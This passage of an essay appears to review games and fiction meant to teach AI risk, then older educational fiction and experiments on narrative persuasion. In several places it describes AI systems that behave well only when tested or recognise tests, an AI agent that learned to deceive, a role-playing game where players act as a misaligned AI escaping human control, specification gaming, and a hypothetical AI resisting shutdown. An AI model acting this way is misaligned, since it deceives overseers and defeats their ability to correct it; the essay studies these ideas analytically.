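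In the browser game *The Choice Before Us*, the player runs a small AI lab. The game's developer, Nick, explains in *A browser game about AI safety* that he made it for a contest, with friends and relatives in mind who have heard of alignment but don't see why it matters. As the lab grows, a rival appears and steals resources if the player builds too slowly. If the player builds too fast and neglects alignment, everybody loses. Later the player can support or oppose an industry-wide safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down, but by then the world depends on the lab's medicines and materials, so the pressure continues. The player wins by building "Tool AI", meaning systems of limited scope that help people instead of replacing them.

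*AI Lab*, a hobby project, is closer to the daily work of training models. The player buys computing power, trains models without overfitting them (fitting the training data too closely to do well on new data), and tries to release something useful before revenue collapses. Alignment decays over time. The maker wanted players to feel tempted to cut corners. The first phase takes about 20 minutes, and the maker planned to add rival labs and regulators in the second.

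All three games let the player improve safety by spending time or money on it. This is a natural way to design a strategy game, but it implies that spending reliably produces safety. In the *Civilization* modification, buying enough safety research always reduces the risk, but real companies don't yet have a reliable method to buy. *AI Lab* is somewhat better because its alignment decays, though the player can still maintain it through constant attention.

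A visible safety score causes a second problem. If players can always see how much danger they are in, they never face an AI that behaves well only during tests, which is the situation Karnofsky worried about. A designer could deal with this by making the score unreliable, so that a reassuring number could mean either that the system is safe or that it has recognised the test. Nick does something similar. As the player's AI becomes more powerful, the game's buttons and displays may start to misbehave, because he wanted misalignment to feel real and a little unsettling.

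The rules about rivals also reflect the designer's opinions. In *The Choice Before Us*, a lab that slows down alone gets robbed, so players learn that restraint by one company fails. They can also learn that an agreement might succeed, but only because someone in the game detects the rival's cheating and has the power to stop it. The designer has assumed this is possible, though whether anybody could do it in reality is one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

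Designers have replied to some of these criticisms. Nick says that his game isn't a simulation, and that he made trade-offs to keep it fun while trying to stay faithful to the spirit of reality. This seems fair for a game meant to start a conversation, though a newcomer can't tell which rules are the trade-offs. MIT Technology Review raised the concern with Avin that his game might spread fear of AI. He answered that players see the risk but also the range of tools they have to reduce it. That is a good reply to the charge of scaremongering, but because the tools in his game work, it doesn't address the worry that games present safety as something players can buy.

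### Winning without the idea

When one developer asked a forum for advice about a planned game on ethics and alignment, a commenter replied that if players don't learn the concepts from the gameplay, the game isn't about those concepts. Another commenter remembered an online game about fishing without exhausting the stock. Its makers wanted players to see the benefits of catch shares, which give each fisher a right to part of the total catch. After playing for half an hour, he was bored and still hadn't seen any mention of catch shares.

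A simple test of a game about alignment is whether someone could win without using the idea it is meant to convey. The *Civilization* modification seems to do badly on this test, because a player can treat safety research as routine upkeep, like feeding a city, and win without knowing what misalignment is. *Universal Paperclips* does better, because nobody can finish it without carrying out the treacherous turn, although a player in a hurry may not stop to think about it.

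The first commenter recommended giving players an alignment task in which the optimistic options end badly. A teacher of game theory suggested a smaller game in which the player and three computer-controlled companies each decide how much risk of destroying the world to accept. Taking more risk than the others earns a higher score if the world survives.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four companies chooses to be careful, taking a 1% risk of destroying the world, or reckless, taking a 5% risk. If the world survives, a company scores 10 points for matching the other three, 15 for taking more risk than they did and 5 for taking less. If it doesn't survive, everyone scores nothing. When the other three are careful, a careful company can expect 9.6 points and a reckless one 13.8. When the other three are reckless, a careful company can expect 4.2 points and a reckless one 8.1. In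 both cases, a company can expect a higher score by being reckless. But if all four are reckless, each can expect only 8.1 points, compared with 9.6 if all are careful, and the chance of destroying the world rises from about 4% to about 19%.

A round of this game takes a minute, and a player can't do well without dealing with the coordination problem. But as another participant in the discussion said, the game doesn't explain why AI would be dangerous, so the player has to accept the 1% and the 5% as given.

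Making such a game enjoyable is a separate difficulty. One developer built four prototypes of a strategy game about AI development, found none of them fun, and switched to an incremental game. Another doubted that anyone could finish a polished game before events made it obsolete. A player who tried *The Choice Before Us* for about a minute told Nick that the beginning was confusing. The player had also found *Universal Paperclips* confusing at first, but had at least known that the goal was to make paperclips.

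A game can avoid the safety score by having players make decisions about particular cases. Nell Watson's *AI Guardians* is a visual novel, a mostly written game with branching choices, set in and around a fictional technology company. The player takes eight roles in turn, and in one of them audits an AI agent that has learned to deceive and must decide when to switch it off. The game also includes a glossary of more than 150 terms and short exercises in testing whether a system accepts correction. This lets Watson cover many more topics than a game with a few numbers could, but the game explains them in text, as an essay could.

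### Role-play with a human referee

Players in a role-playing game can propose any action and a person decides what happens, whereas a computer game can respond only to actions that its designer foresaw. *The Treacherous Turn* is a tabletop role-playing game that began as a project mentored by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo (2023) writes in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* that the players jointly act as a misaligned AI in the modern world, while a game master controls the humans who try to stop it.

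The starter scenario illustrates specification gaming. The players take the role of an AI that was built to play games and is now in an unfamiliar one, where the score depends on expressions of human happiness. Expressions are easier to produce than happiness, and players score by finding this loophole, so they can see without being told that the objective is badly stated.

Kokotajlo also wanted the game to be useful to people who already work on AI safety. Someone with a view about how companies will build advanced AI and what precautions they will take can write that into a scenario and let others look for ways to defeat it. The game gives players good practice in thinking like an adversary. As in *Universal Paperclips*, though, they are misaligned from the start and never see how they became that way.

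*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated role-play in which participants act as governments, companies or AI systems. Avin helped create this one too. It began as an unstructured role-play in 2017 and gained firm rules in 2019. Usually, 8 to 12 participants form four teams, two representing states (typically the United States and China) and two representing technology companies.

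Each turn, a team divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. It also chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything the players can think of. The limit is deliberately low, so a government that uses one action on a crisis over Taiwan has only one left for AI. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' moves, and can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength. The later rules include victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everybody loses.

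*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. The company teams generally ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority among themselves. Teams stole one another's secrets. Companies usually sided with their own country, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

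These results shouldn't be treated as forecasts. A game that starts with rival teams developing a powerful technology is likely to produce a race. The paper relies on the memories of three facilitators who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. The players weren't typical either, since at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Still, the companies' practice of talking about safety in public and neglecting it in private is more interesting than the race, because players came up with it without any rule requiring it.

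*Intelligence Rising* uses a human referee to keep safety from being something players can simply buy. The facilitator decides how safe an advanced AI turns out to be, so a team can't be sure it has spent enough. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators decide this in different ways. The game's most important rule therefore depends partly on one person's judgement, whereas anyone can read the exact rules of *Universal Paperclips* by opening its source code in a browser.

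*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper on the exercise, shows that the exercise's designers wanted to educate people and raise awareness, and also to reveal plausible futures and gaps in research. These aims can conflict, because a facilitator who wants to teach the dangers of a race has a reason to let it go badly, while one who wants to find out what would happen should have no preference about the outcome.

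### Games for testing AI systems

Encultured AI, a start-up, announced in August 2022 that it was building a video game to test AI systems rather than to explain alignment to players. People would enjoy themselves in a shared world, and researchers would introduce experimental AI systems to see how they got on with the players. If an AI spoiled the fun, by wrecking things or by changing the game's culture in ways players disliked, that would be a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. The company hoped eventually to challenge the leading AI developers to have their systems play in a way that people would endorse.

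A game for testing AI systems could succeed even if no player learns what alignment means. It needs many people to behave naturally, and a lecture on AI risk might make that harder. An explanatory game can use an invented AI, as Lantz did, but a testing game needs real AI systems, and its results are useful only if those systems behave the same way outside the game.

Commenters doubted that they would. One argued that once an AI realises it is in a game, researchers can learn almost nothing from its behaviour there about how it will behave elsewhere, and that members of the public would not try to keep the secret. That objection has become stronger since 2022 because models now regularly recognise tests. The same commenter thought a handful of experts could keep the secret better but would generate too little data. Another pointed out that an AI that plans and bargains with strangers could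 itself be dangerous, and a third asked whether this was the beginning of *Friendship Is Optimal*.

One commenter on Encultured AI's announcement, who had been part of several failed attempts to make a game, complained that it contained a lot about AI and nothing about what players would do. He estimated about an 80% chance that the company would give up within a year. Two years later, another commenter noticed that the company had moved into healthcare and asked whether anyone else should take up the idea.

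## Earlier fiction and games that taught technical ideas

Writers and game designers were explaining technical ideas to the public long before anyone worried about AI, and some evidence about their older works survives. Some wanted to teach a principle of economics, physics or management. Readers can still check whether those works got the principle right and roughly how many people bought them, but hardly anyone tested what the buyers learned. Others wanted to alarm people about a technology. Pollsters and archivists left better evidence about these works, especially a television film on nuclear war.

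### Harriet Martineau's tales of economics

Between 1832 and 1834 the English writer Harriet Martineau published *Illustrations of Political Economy*, a monthly series of short novels about what is now called economics. She arranged the tales under production, distribution, exchange and consumption and, according to Dalley's *On Martineau's Illustrations of Political Economy, 1832-34*, set out to "embody each leading principle in a character". For each tale, she wrote down her own ideas on the topic, read the relevant chapters of the standard authorities, and reduced it all to a summary of principles, which she attached to the tale.

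Each instalment sold about 10,000 copies, and the series reached an estimated 144,000 readers, including Princess Victoria, the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge and members of Parliament. Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, evidently thought Martineau's fiction would be useful, because he then encouraged her to write tales about the poor laws, which Parliament reformed in 1834. But the government had set up a commission on the subject before she wrote those tales, so his interest doesn't show that they changed any votes.

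Martineau's *A Manchester Strike* faithfully taught its readers an economic principle that was mistaken. The
story teaches that employers have a limited fund for wages, which the workers share. If the fund is £1,000 a week and there are 1,000 workers, the average wage is £1, and a strike can only use up money that would have gone into the fund. In the story the strike fails, and its decent, capable leader ends up cleaning the streets, which seemed to prove the theory. Many economists of the day believed in the wages fund, but John Stuart Mill, the most eminent of them, gave it up in 1869.

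### Mr Tompkins and the slow speed of light

The physicist George Gamow began publishing his stories about Mr Tompkins, a bank clerk, in 1938. Mr Tompkins goes to a lecture on relativity, falls asleep, and dreams of a city where light travels only a little faster than a bicycle. Relativity applies at every speed, but its effects are too small to notice until something moves at a good fraction of the speed of light. Gamow kept the theory the same and lowered the speed of light, so that the effects appear in an ordinary street.

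Suppose that light in the city travels at 15 miles an hour and a cyclist rides at 12. Lengths along the direction of travel shrink to √(1 − (12/15)²), or 0.6, of their normal value. To someone on the pavement, a bicycle five feet long measures three feet, and the cyclist's watch advances 36 minutes for every hour on the street's clocks. When Mr Tompkins gets on a bicycle himself, he expects to become thinner, but he feels normal and the street gets shorter. Gamow has his hero change places to show that each observer finds the other contracted, a part of the theory that students often struggle with.

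Gamow also had Mr Tompkins *see* the cyclist flattened, an error that nobody corrected for about twenty years. In 1959 James Terrell and Roger Penrose separately pointed out that a fast-moving object would generally look rotated, because light from its far parts takes longer to arrive than light from its near parts. Careful measurements would still find the object shortened. Gamow had printed the professor's lectures along with the dreams, which let readers check the stories against the theory, but the lectures didn't help with a mistake that most physicists were also making.

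Publishers have reissued the stories many times, and physicists sometimes mention having loved them when young. This is good evidence that people enjoy the books, but much weaker evidence that the books taught relativity to people who weren't going to study physics anyway.

### Dice and matches in *The Goal*

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management consultant, published *The Goal* with Jeff Cox in 1984, a novel about Alex Rogo, who has three months to save a failing factory. Goldratt used it to teach the theory of constraints, which holds that the slowest step in a process limits the output of the whole, so improving any other step achieves little. The book has sold millions of copies, and many business schools assign it.

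Rogo works out part of the theory while leading a troop of scouts on a hike. At lunch he lines up some bowls and gives the boys a die and a box of matches. The first boy rolls the die and moves that many matches from the box into the next bowl. Each boy after him rolls and passes on that many matches, or all he has if his bowl holds fewer. A die roll averages 3.5, so it seems the line should deliver 3.5 matches a round.

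In this three-player run, the rolls are chosen so that each player gets every number from 1 to 6 exactly once, which gives all three an average of 3.5.

| Round | First player rolls and moves | Second player rolls | Second player moves | Third player rolls | Line delivers | Matches left in bowls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
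| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 21 | 19 | 21 | 17 | |

The line delivers 17 matches instead of 21, or about 2.8 a round. In rounds 2 and 3, the third player rolls two more than the number of matches he has, so he loses two moves each time. A low roll always reduces output by the full amount, while a high roll helps only if there are matches waiting, so good and bad luck don't cancel out.

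The loss is worst at the start, when the bowls are empty. In the first round, a line of two players delivers the lower of two rolls, which averages 2.53, while a line of five delivers the lowest of five, which averages 1.57. As matches pile up between the players, those later in the line run short less often. Two players average about 3.0 matches a round over ten rounds and about 3.3 over a hundred, but by the hundredth round about 18 matches are in the bowl between them. A factory can recover the lost output this way only by filling the floor with half-finished goods, which cost money.

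On the hike, Rogo puts Herbie, the slowest boy, at the front and shares out the contents of the boy's heavy pack. In the factory, he finds the machines that slow everything else down, keeps them busy, and stops the other departments from producing more than those machines can handle.

Goldratt invented what happens to Rogo's factory, but anyone with a few dice can repeat the match game and get a similar result, so readers can check the central claim themselves. The game doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real factory, because a die varies far more than most machines do. If each player moved either 3 or 4 matches, with equal chances, a line of two would deliver an average of 3.25 in the first round, a much smaller loss than with dice.

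### The Landlord's Game becomes Monopoly

Elizabeth Magie patented *The Landlord's Game* in 1904. She followed the economist Henry George, who thought that landowners grew rich from the work of everyone around them and that governments should tax the value of land instead of wages or trade. Players go round a board, collecting wages each time they complete a circuit and paying rent when they land on someone else's property. Magie later offered two sets of rules. Under one, landlords keep the rent until they have ruined everyone else. Under the other, the rent from land goes into a public fund, and all the players get richer.

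Magie's argument depended on players comparing the two sets of rules. The same people with the same dice would have a miserable evening under the first and a pleasant one under the second, and would conclude that the rules were to blame. But players made their own boards and passed the game on, mostly with only the first set of rules. Charles Darrow sold a version to Parker Brothers in 1935 as *Monopoly*, and the company bought Magie's patent for $500. Hasbro, which now owns the game, has claimed sales of more than 275 million copies.

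Monopoly has reached more people than any other work in this section, but hardly any of them know that it began as an argument against landlords. The part of Magie's lesson that follows from the rules has survived. Anyone who has lost at Monopoly has felt how a small early lead in property turns into total control. But the rules make this the way to win. Players dropped the second version of the game, which carried Magie's message, because the first was more fun. Without the second version, nothing in the game suggests that the outcome is unjust or avoidable.

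### The Day After

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. According to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched it, making it the most-watched television film up to that time. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had been telling the public that nuclear war was survivable, and one recommended digging a ditch and covering it with doors and dirt. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to call Reagan a liar.

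Activists who wanted a "freeze" on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and expected many new recruits, while conservatives expected hysteria. Both groups assumed that the film would change what people thought, and researchers were, unusually, prepared to test whether it did.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found that the film did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The only surprise was a shift in Reagan's favour, of the kind presidents often get in a crisis.

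In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds. They rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive it, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, more of them said they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially among those who had watched the film.

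The two studies can be reconciled because Crossen and colleagues report mainly on opinions about weapons and policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings, expectations and intentions. A person can become much more frightened of nuclear war and still think the government's policy is the best way to avoid it.

Neither study isolates the effect of the film. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who hadn't watched it. They attributed this to the film's enormous publicity, which is plausible, but news that the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany could have had a similar effect. The single-evening survey mostly avoids this problem but can't detect slow changes in opinion. It may also have picked up reactions to ABC's interview with Secretary of State George Shultz immediately after the film, in which he said that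 preventing nuclear war was already the aim of American policy.

The White House had planned this. Two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983 that he and his staff knew the film was "'anti-nuke' propaganda" but were going to "take it over" and use it to defend what they were already doing. In his survey of the research on fiction, Underwood suggests that the film worked on Republicans because it was non-partisan, so they did not need to treat it as an attack. Reagan, however, did privately treat it as an attack, and he responded by publicly agreeing with it.

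The film had nonetheless moved Reagan. After watching a tape at Camp David, he wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". People who believe in the power of fiction quote this line more often than what follows, where Reagan concludes that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and make sure there is never a nuclear war. Overpeck found no immediate effect on his foreign policy, apart from an order to speed up the missile defence research he had announced months earlier.

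Reagan later negotiated seriously with the Soviet Union to reduce nuclear weapons, and Underwood lists him among the important people whom a film turned against these weapons. His diary supports the claim that the film upset him, but it also describes another possible influence. On the same day he wrote about the response to the broadcast, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on the government's plan in the event of a nuclear attack. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience".

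### WarGames

There is better evidence that *WarGames* affected policy. It opened in June 1983 and, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings*, earned more than $125 million worldwide. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

The journalist Fred Kaplan pieced together Reagan's response to *WarGames* from interviews and documents in Reagan's presidential library. According to Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Reagan watched the film at Camp David the night after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes and described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really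 happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists had been worried for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers. Donald Latham, the official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's and knew that American intelligence was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications. The film's screenwriters had also consulted Ware, because they doubted that a military computer could be reached by telephone. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a line open.

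Government papers are consistent with Kaplan's account but don't confirm it. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains a draft of the directive and a covering note, in which an official explains that a White House staff member had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 policy. The group first met on 29 August, 12 weeks after Reagan saw the film. The old policy dealt with telecommunications, and the official remarks that adding computers changed its scope significantly. But the note doesn't mention the film, and press reports that summer could also explain the timing. They described a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

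The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives the rapid spread of microelectronics as the reason for acting. The government was buying computers so quickly that it would probably have needed such a policy before long. The most reasonable conclusion is that *WarGames* led a president to ask a question that brought forward work officials already knew how to do. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* and Modern War Institute's *Video Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare Secrecy* give the same history, but both rely on Kaplan, so they don't independently confirm it.

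The directive gave the National Security Agency, which the law barred from spying on Americans, responsibility for protecting computers across the country, including private ones. Congress objected and passed a law to override it.

### Slaughterbots

Academics and activists released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 to warn about autonomous weapons. In it, swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill thousands of people for their political beliefs. According to the World Economic Forum's *Science fiction could save us from bad technology*, the film attracted more than 3 million views, helped start a public debate, and put pressure on diplomats discussing such weapons at the United Nations.

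The article offers no evidence for the last claim, such as a diplomat who mentioned the film or a government that changed its position. States had been discussing the subject at the UN since 2014, and campaigners had been lobbying them for longer. In 2019 the participating countries agreed on non-binding guiding principles. The film may have helped, but the same events could easily have happened without it. Experiments on public opinion about autonomous weapons are a better guide to the effects of such stories than view counts.

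### Why the famous cases mislead

Harms's essay in favour of fiction lists many works that changed history. One of the best cases is Leo Szilard, a physicist who had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs. Szilard said the book made a great impression on him, although he took it for mere fiction. He remembered it in 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms, and he set out to prove Rutherford wrong. Szilard's testimony is specific and first-hand, but the list includes almost no failures, so readers can't tell from it how often fiction works.

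Survivorship bias is the error of judging a method only by the cases that succeeded. Suppose 500 novels, films and games about dangerous technologies have no effect, but governments happen to act on the subjects of ten of them within two years of release. Those ten would appear to have changed policy, and people would write about them and overlook the other 490.

Overpeck mentions several other works about nuclear war from the same few years as *The Day After*, including the television series *World War III*, the film *Testament*, and songs by Nena and Sting. Nobody credits these with changing policy. An even better comparison is *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. Lists of influential fiction don't include it, although critics feared that it would turn Americans against the UN, and it dismayed the UN's Secretary-General.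 William Adams, who had helped study *The Day After*, surveyed viewers' opinions again. EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank, reported that the share of his sample who thought the UN was doing a good job was 49% before the series and 50% afterwards.

Harms admits that for each person who chose a career because of a story, several others chose theirs for ordinary reasons. He also suggests that Reagan's enthusiasm for missile defence came partly from a 1940 spy film that Reagan starred in, but concedes that this may be a coincidence.

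A second difficulty is that successful works often appear when people are already worried. By 1982, polls found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, and hundreds of thousands marched for one in New York that June, so *The Day After* had few people left to convert. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell found that the public's expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time the film appeared. Overpeck concludes that the debate shaped the film and people's responses to it more than the film shaped the debate.

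Such a work can still be useful. *The Day After* had an audience because people were already concerned, and organisations that were already active could use the film. The doctors' group Physicians for Social Responsibility got its members onto more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. The effect of *WarGames* depended even more on earlier work, since Reagan's question would have achieved nothing if Latham hadn't known the answer. A novelist writing about AI can't create that kind of expertise, but can hope that a powerful reader will ask somebody who has it.

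People may also take a different lesson from the one the author intended. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to win sympathy for the workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Readers were more upset about what was in their sausages, and Congress passed food laws within months. Sinclair was disappointed, although his novel was a success by most standards. After *The Day After* aired, an American news programme followed two families who agreed about the film's message but not its merits. One family, which already supported a nuclear freeze, thought the film would wake people up. The other called it propaganda to make Americans disarm.

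*WarGames* warns about automation as well as hackers. At the start, many officers hesitate to launch their missiles in a drill, so the military replaces them with a computer. The computer then can't tell a game from a war and keeps trying to win. After seeing the film, President Reagan asked General Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into military computers. The directive that followed, NSDD-145, therefore covers protecting computers from intruders, but not what the military should let a computer decide.

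## Experiments on whether stories teach and persuade

The surveys around *The Day After* couldn't separate the effect of the film from that of its publicity. An experiment can, because the researcher decides at random who gets the story, so any later difference between the groups comes from the story or from chance. If the other group gets nothing, the experiment tests whether the story had any effect. To test whether a story works better than an essay, researchers give the other group an essay with the same information (an active control). Psychologists have run dozens of experiments of both kinds, mostly about health and prejudice.

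### Getting lost in a story

The main theory behind these experiments is narrative transportation. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines it as absorption in a story, combining attention, mental images and feelings. The metaphor comes from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who goes some way from home, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. The reader loses touch with facts that contradict the story, among other things.

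Green and Brock suggest three ways that absorption in a story, or "transportation", could change beliefs. Imagined events may feel a little like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers also grow attached to characters, whose opinions then carry more weight. Finally, absorbed readers may argue back less, because stopping to dispute a point would interrupt the story. Someone reading an essay on AI risk is likely to look for weak steps in the argument, but someone who wants to know whether Harry will escape Voldemort has less attention to spare for that. Green and Appel's (2024) review of later research still lists reduced resistance to persuasion as a possible result of transportation.

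Green and Brock measured transportation with a questionnaire of 15 statements, which readers rate on a seven-point scale. Agreeing that they could easily picture the events raises a reader's score, and agreeing that their mind wandered lowers it. The first test story was a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall. Among 97 readers, those who scored higher also held more beliefs that fitted the story. In a second experiment, with 69 readers, those who were highly transported found fewer false notes in the story.

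Neither result shows that absorption changes beliefs, since people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. To address this, the fourth experiment used a different story and gave its 258 readers varying instructions on how to read it. Readers whose instructions made them less absorbed also agreed less with the story. The instructions may have changed other things, such as how much of the story people took in, but this is much better evidence than the earlier correlations.

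Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or what they came to believe. This is worrying because a real murder at least proves that such a thing can happen, so someone weighing the evidence should care about the label.

### False facts from a fake kidnapping

In *The Kidnapping*, a story that psychologists have used in several experiments, a radical political group seizes a student named Brad, in what turns out to be a hoax by his parents, his friends and an actor. The characters also discuss real-world matters, such as whether toothbrushing is good for teeth, and half of their claims are false. For *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) moved the story to Heidelberg, added a love affair, and wrote two versions, so that each of the characters' 16 claims was true in one and false in the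 other. They gave the story to 58 people at the University of Cologne, and another 23 people read an unrelated story.

They then asked participants to rate, on a nine-point scale, how far they agreed with statements on the same subjects. Half answered immediately and half two weeks later. People who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth than those who had read the unrelated story, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no clear difference, presumably because most people already believed them.

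Psychologists call an effect that grows like this a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that readers at first discount a claim because it comes from a story, then forget the source but remember the claim. Appel and Richter cite an experiment by Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) in which people could usually say which information came from a story shortly after reading it, but were less accurate a week later.

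The evidence that the effect grows is weak. Each person answered only once, so the growth comes from comparing 29 people with 29 others. The gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, which is statistically significant, but part of this came from slightly higher agreement with the true claims. For false claims alone, the increase was 0.27 points with a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance.

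The evidence that readers absorb false claims at all is stronger, because both groups did so and other researchers had already found the same thing with earlier versions of the story. The effect is still modest, at 0.6 points on a nine-point scale.

Appel and Richter also measured how much their participants enjoyed hard thinking. Those who enjoyed it most agreed more strongly with the true claims they had read, but were no less persuaded by the false ones. Readers of rationalist fiction presumably enjoy hard thinking more than most people do, but this result suggests that it may not protect them from false claims in the stories.

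The false claims in *The Kidnapping* were asides unrelated to the plot. Harms picked up his mistaken belief about who owns Disney World in much the same way. Readers probably examine a novel's central claim more carefully, especially if they know the author wants to convince them of it. The result may therefore apply better to the incidental details of a story about AI than to its main message.

### Fictional evidence

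A reader who believes a claim about toothbrushing because a character in *The Kidnapping* made it is treating something the author chose to write as evidence about the world. Yudkowsky warned against generalising from fictional evidence in a 2007 essay, three years before he began publishing HPMOR. Authors pick events because they make a good story, so what happens in a novel is almost no guide to how often it happens, or would happen, in reality. This applies equally to stories in which AI saves everyone and stories in which it kills everyone.

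Bayes' rule can express the objection in numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. Novelists would write about runaway machines whether or not the danger were real, because such machines make good plots. If a novel like this is equally likely in both cases, reading it should leave the reader at 10%. But if a controlled experiment finds that an AI system resists shutdown, and that result is three times as likely when the danger is real, the reader should go up to 25%. A reader who goes up to 25% because of the novel has mistakenly given it the same weight as the experiment.

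Readers who picture events easily score higher on Green and Brock's questionnaire, which measures absorption in a story, and high scorers agree more with the story. Details can therefore make a plot more convincing, but they often make it less probable, since each one is another thing that has to be true. Judging a more detailed scenario likelier than a simpler version of it is called the conjunction fallacy.

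A defender of fiction can reply that a story may give readers a hypothesis without evidence for it. Someone who has never imagined an AI that behaves well only during tests has no reason to ask whether models can recognise tests. After reading a story about such an AI, they know to look for what researchers have observed. Leo Szilard used H. G. Wells's novel in this way, since his reasons for thinking a chain reaction might work came from physics.

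The reply is sound, but it depends on readers keeping the hypothesis separate from the evidence, and the kidnapping experiments suggest that many don't. Appel and Richter thought that reminding people where they had read a claim might stop its influence from growing, but they didn't test this. Authors can also help readers tell the two apart, as Gamow did by printing the professor's lectures along with Mr Tompkins's dreams, and Gwern did by linking the steps of his plot to research papers.

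### How much stories change people's minds

In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) averaged the results of many experiments. They found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, which means that exposure accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure came from only five studies. They got mixed results on whether it mattered that a story was fictional.

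*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a larger meta-analysis of 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 participants, all using films, television programmes or audio dramas. In 63 of the comparisons, the control group got nothing or something unrelated. The stories changed attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would make the average audience member more persuaded than about 59% of people who hadn't seen or heard the story, where 50% would mean no effect.

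The results were unclear on whether stories make people consider an issue more important. Only four experiments measured this, and their average effect of 0.16 was too uncertain to rule out zero. This matters for AI risk because most people who write about it want readers to treat it as urgent.

Effects also varied by setting, averaging 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in the field, where the average was again too uncertain to rule out zero. People in a laboratory sit through the whole story because a researcher is there, but people at home can get bored and stop. Most people would read a novel or play a browser game about AI at home, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

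Rahmani and colleagues found some sign that stories work better against prejudice than on other subjects, possibly because they lead viewers to sympathise with an outsider. This could be a problem for stories about AI, because in some of them the most sympathetic outsider is the AI. *Crystal Society*, for example, is told entirely from the point of view of the AI that readers are supposed to worry about.

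Stories with an educational purpose did about as well as ordinary entertainment, with average effects of 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. They may have done slightly better than these averages suggest, because researchers were much more likely to test them in the field, where effects tend to be smaller. There is no sign in these figures that having a purpose stops a story from persuading people, although some fans resented the lectures in HPMOR. The figures are a better guide to persuasion than to teaching, because Rahmani and colleagues left out studies of what pupils learned in class.

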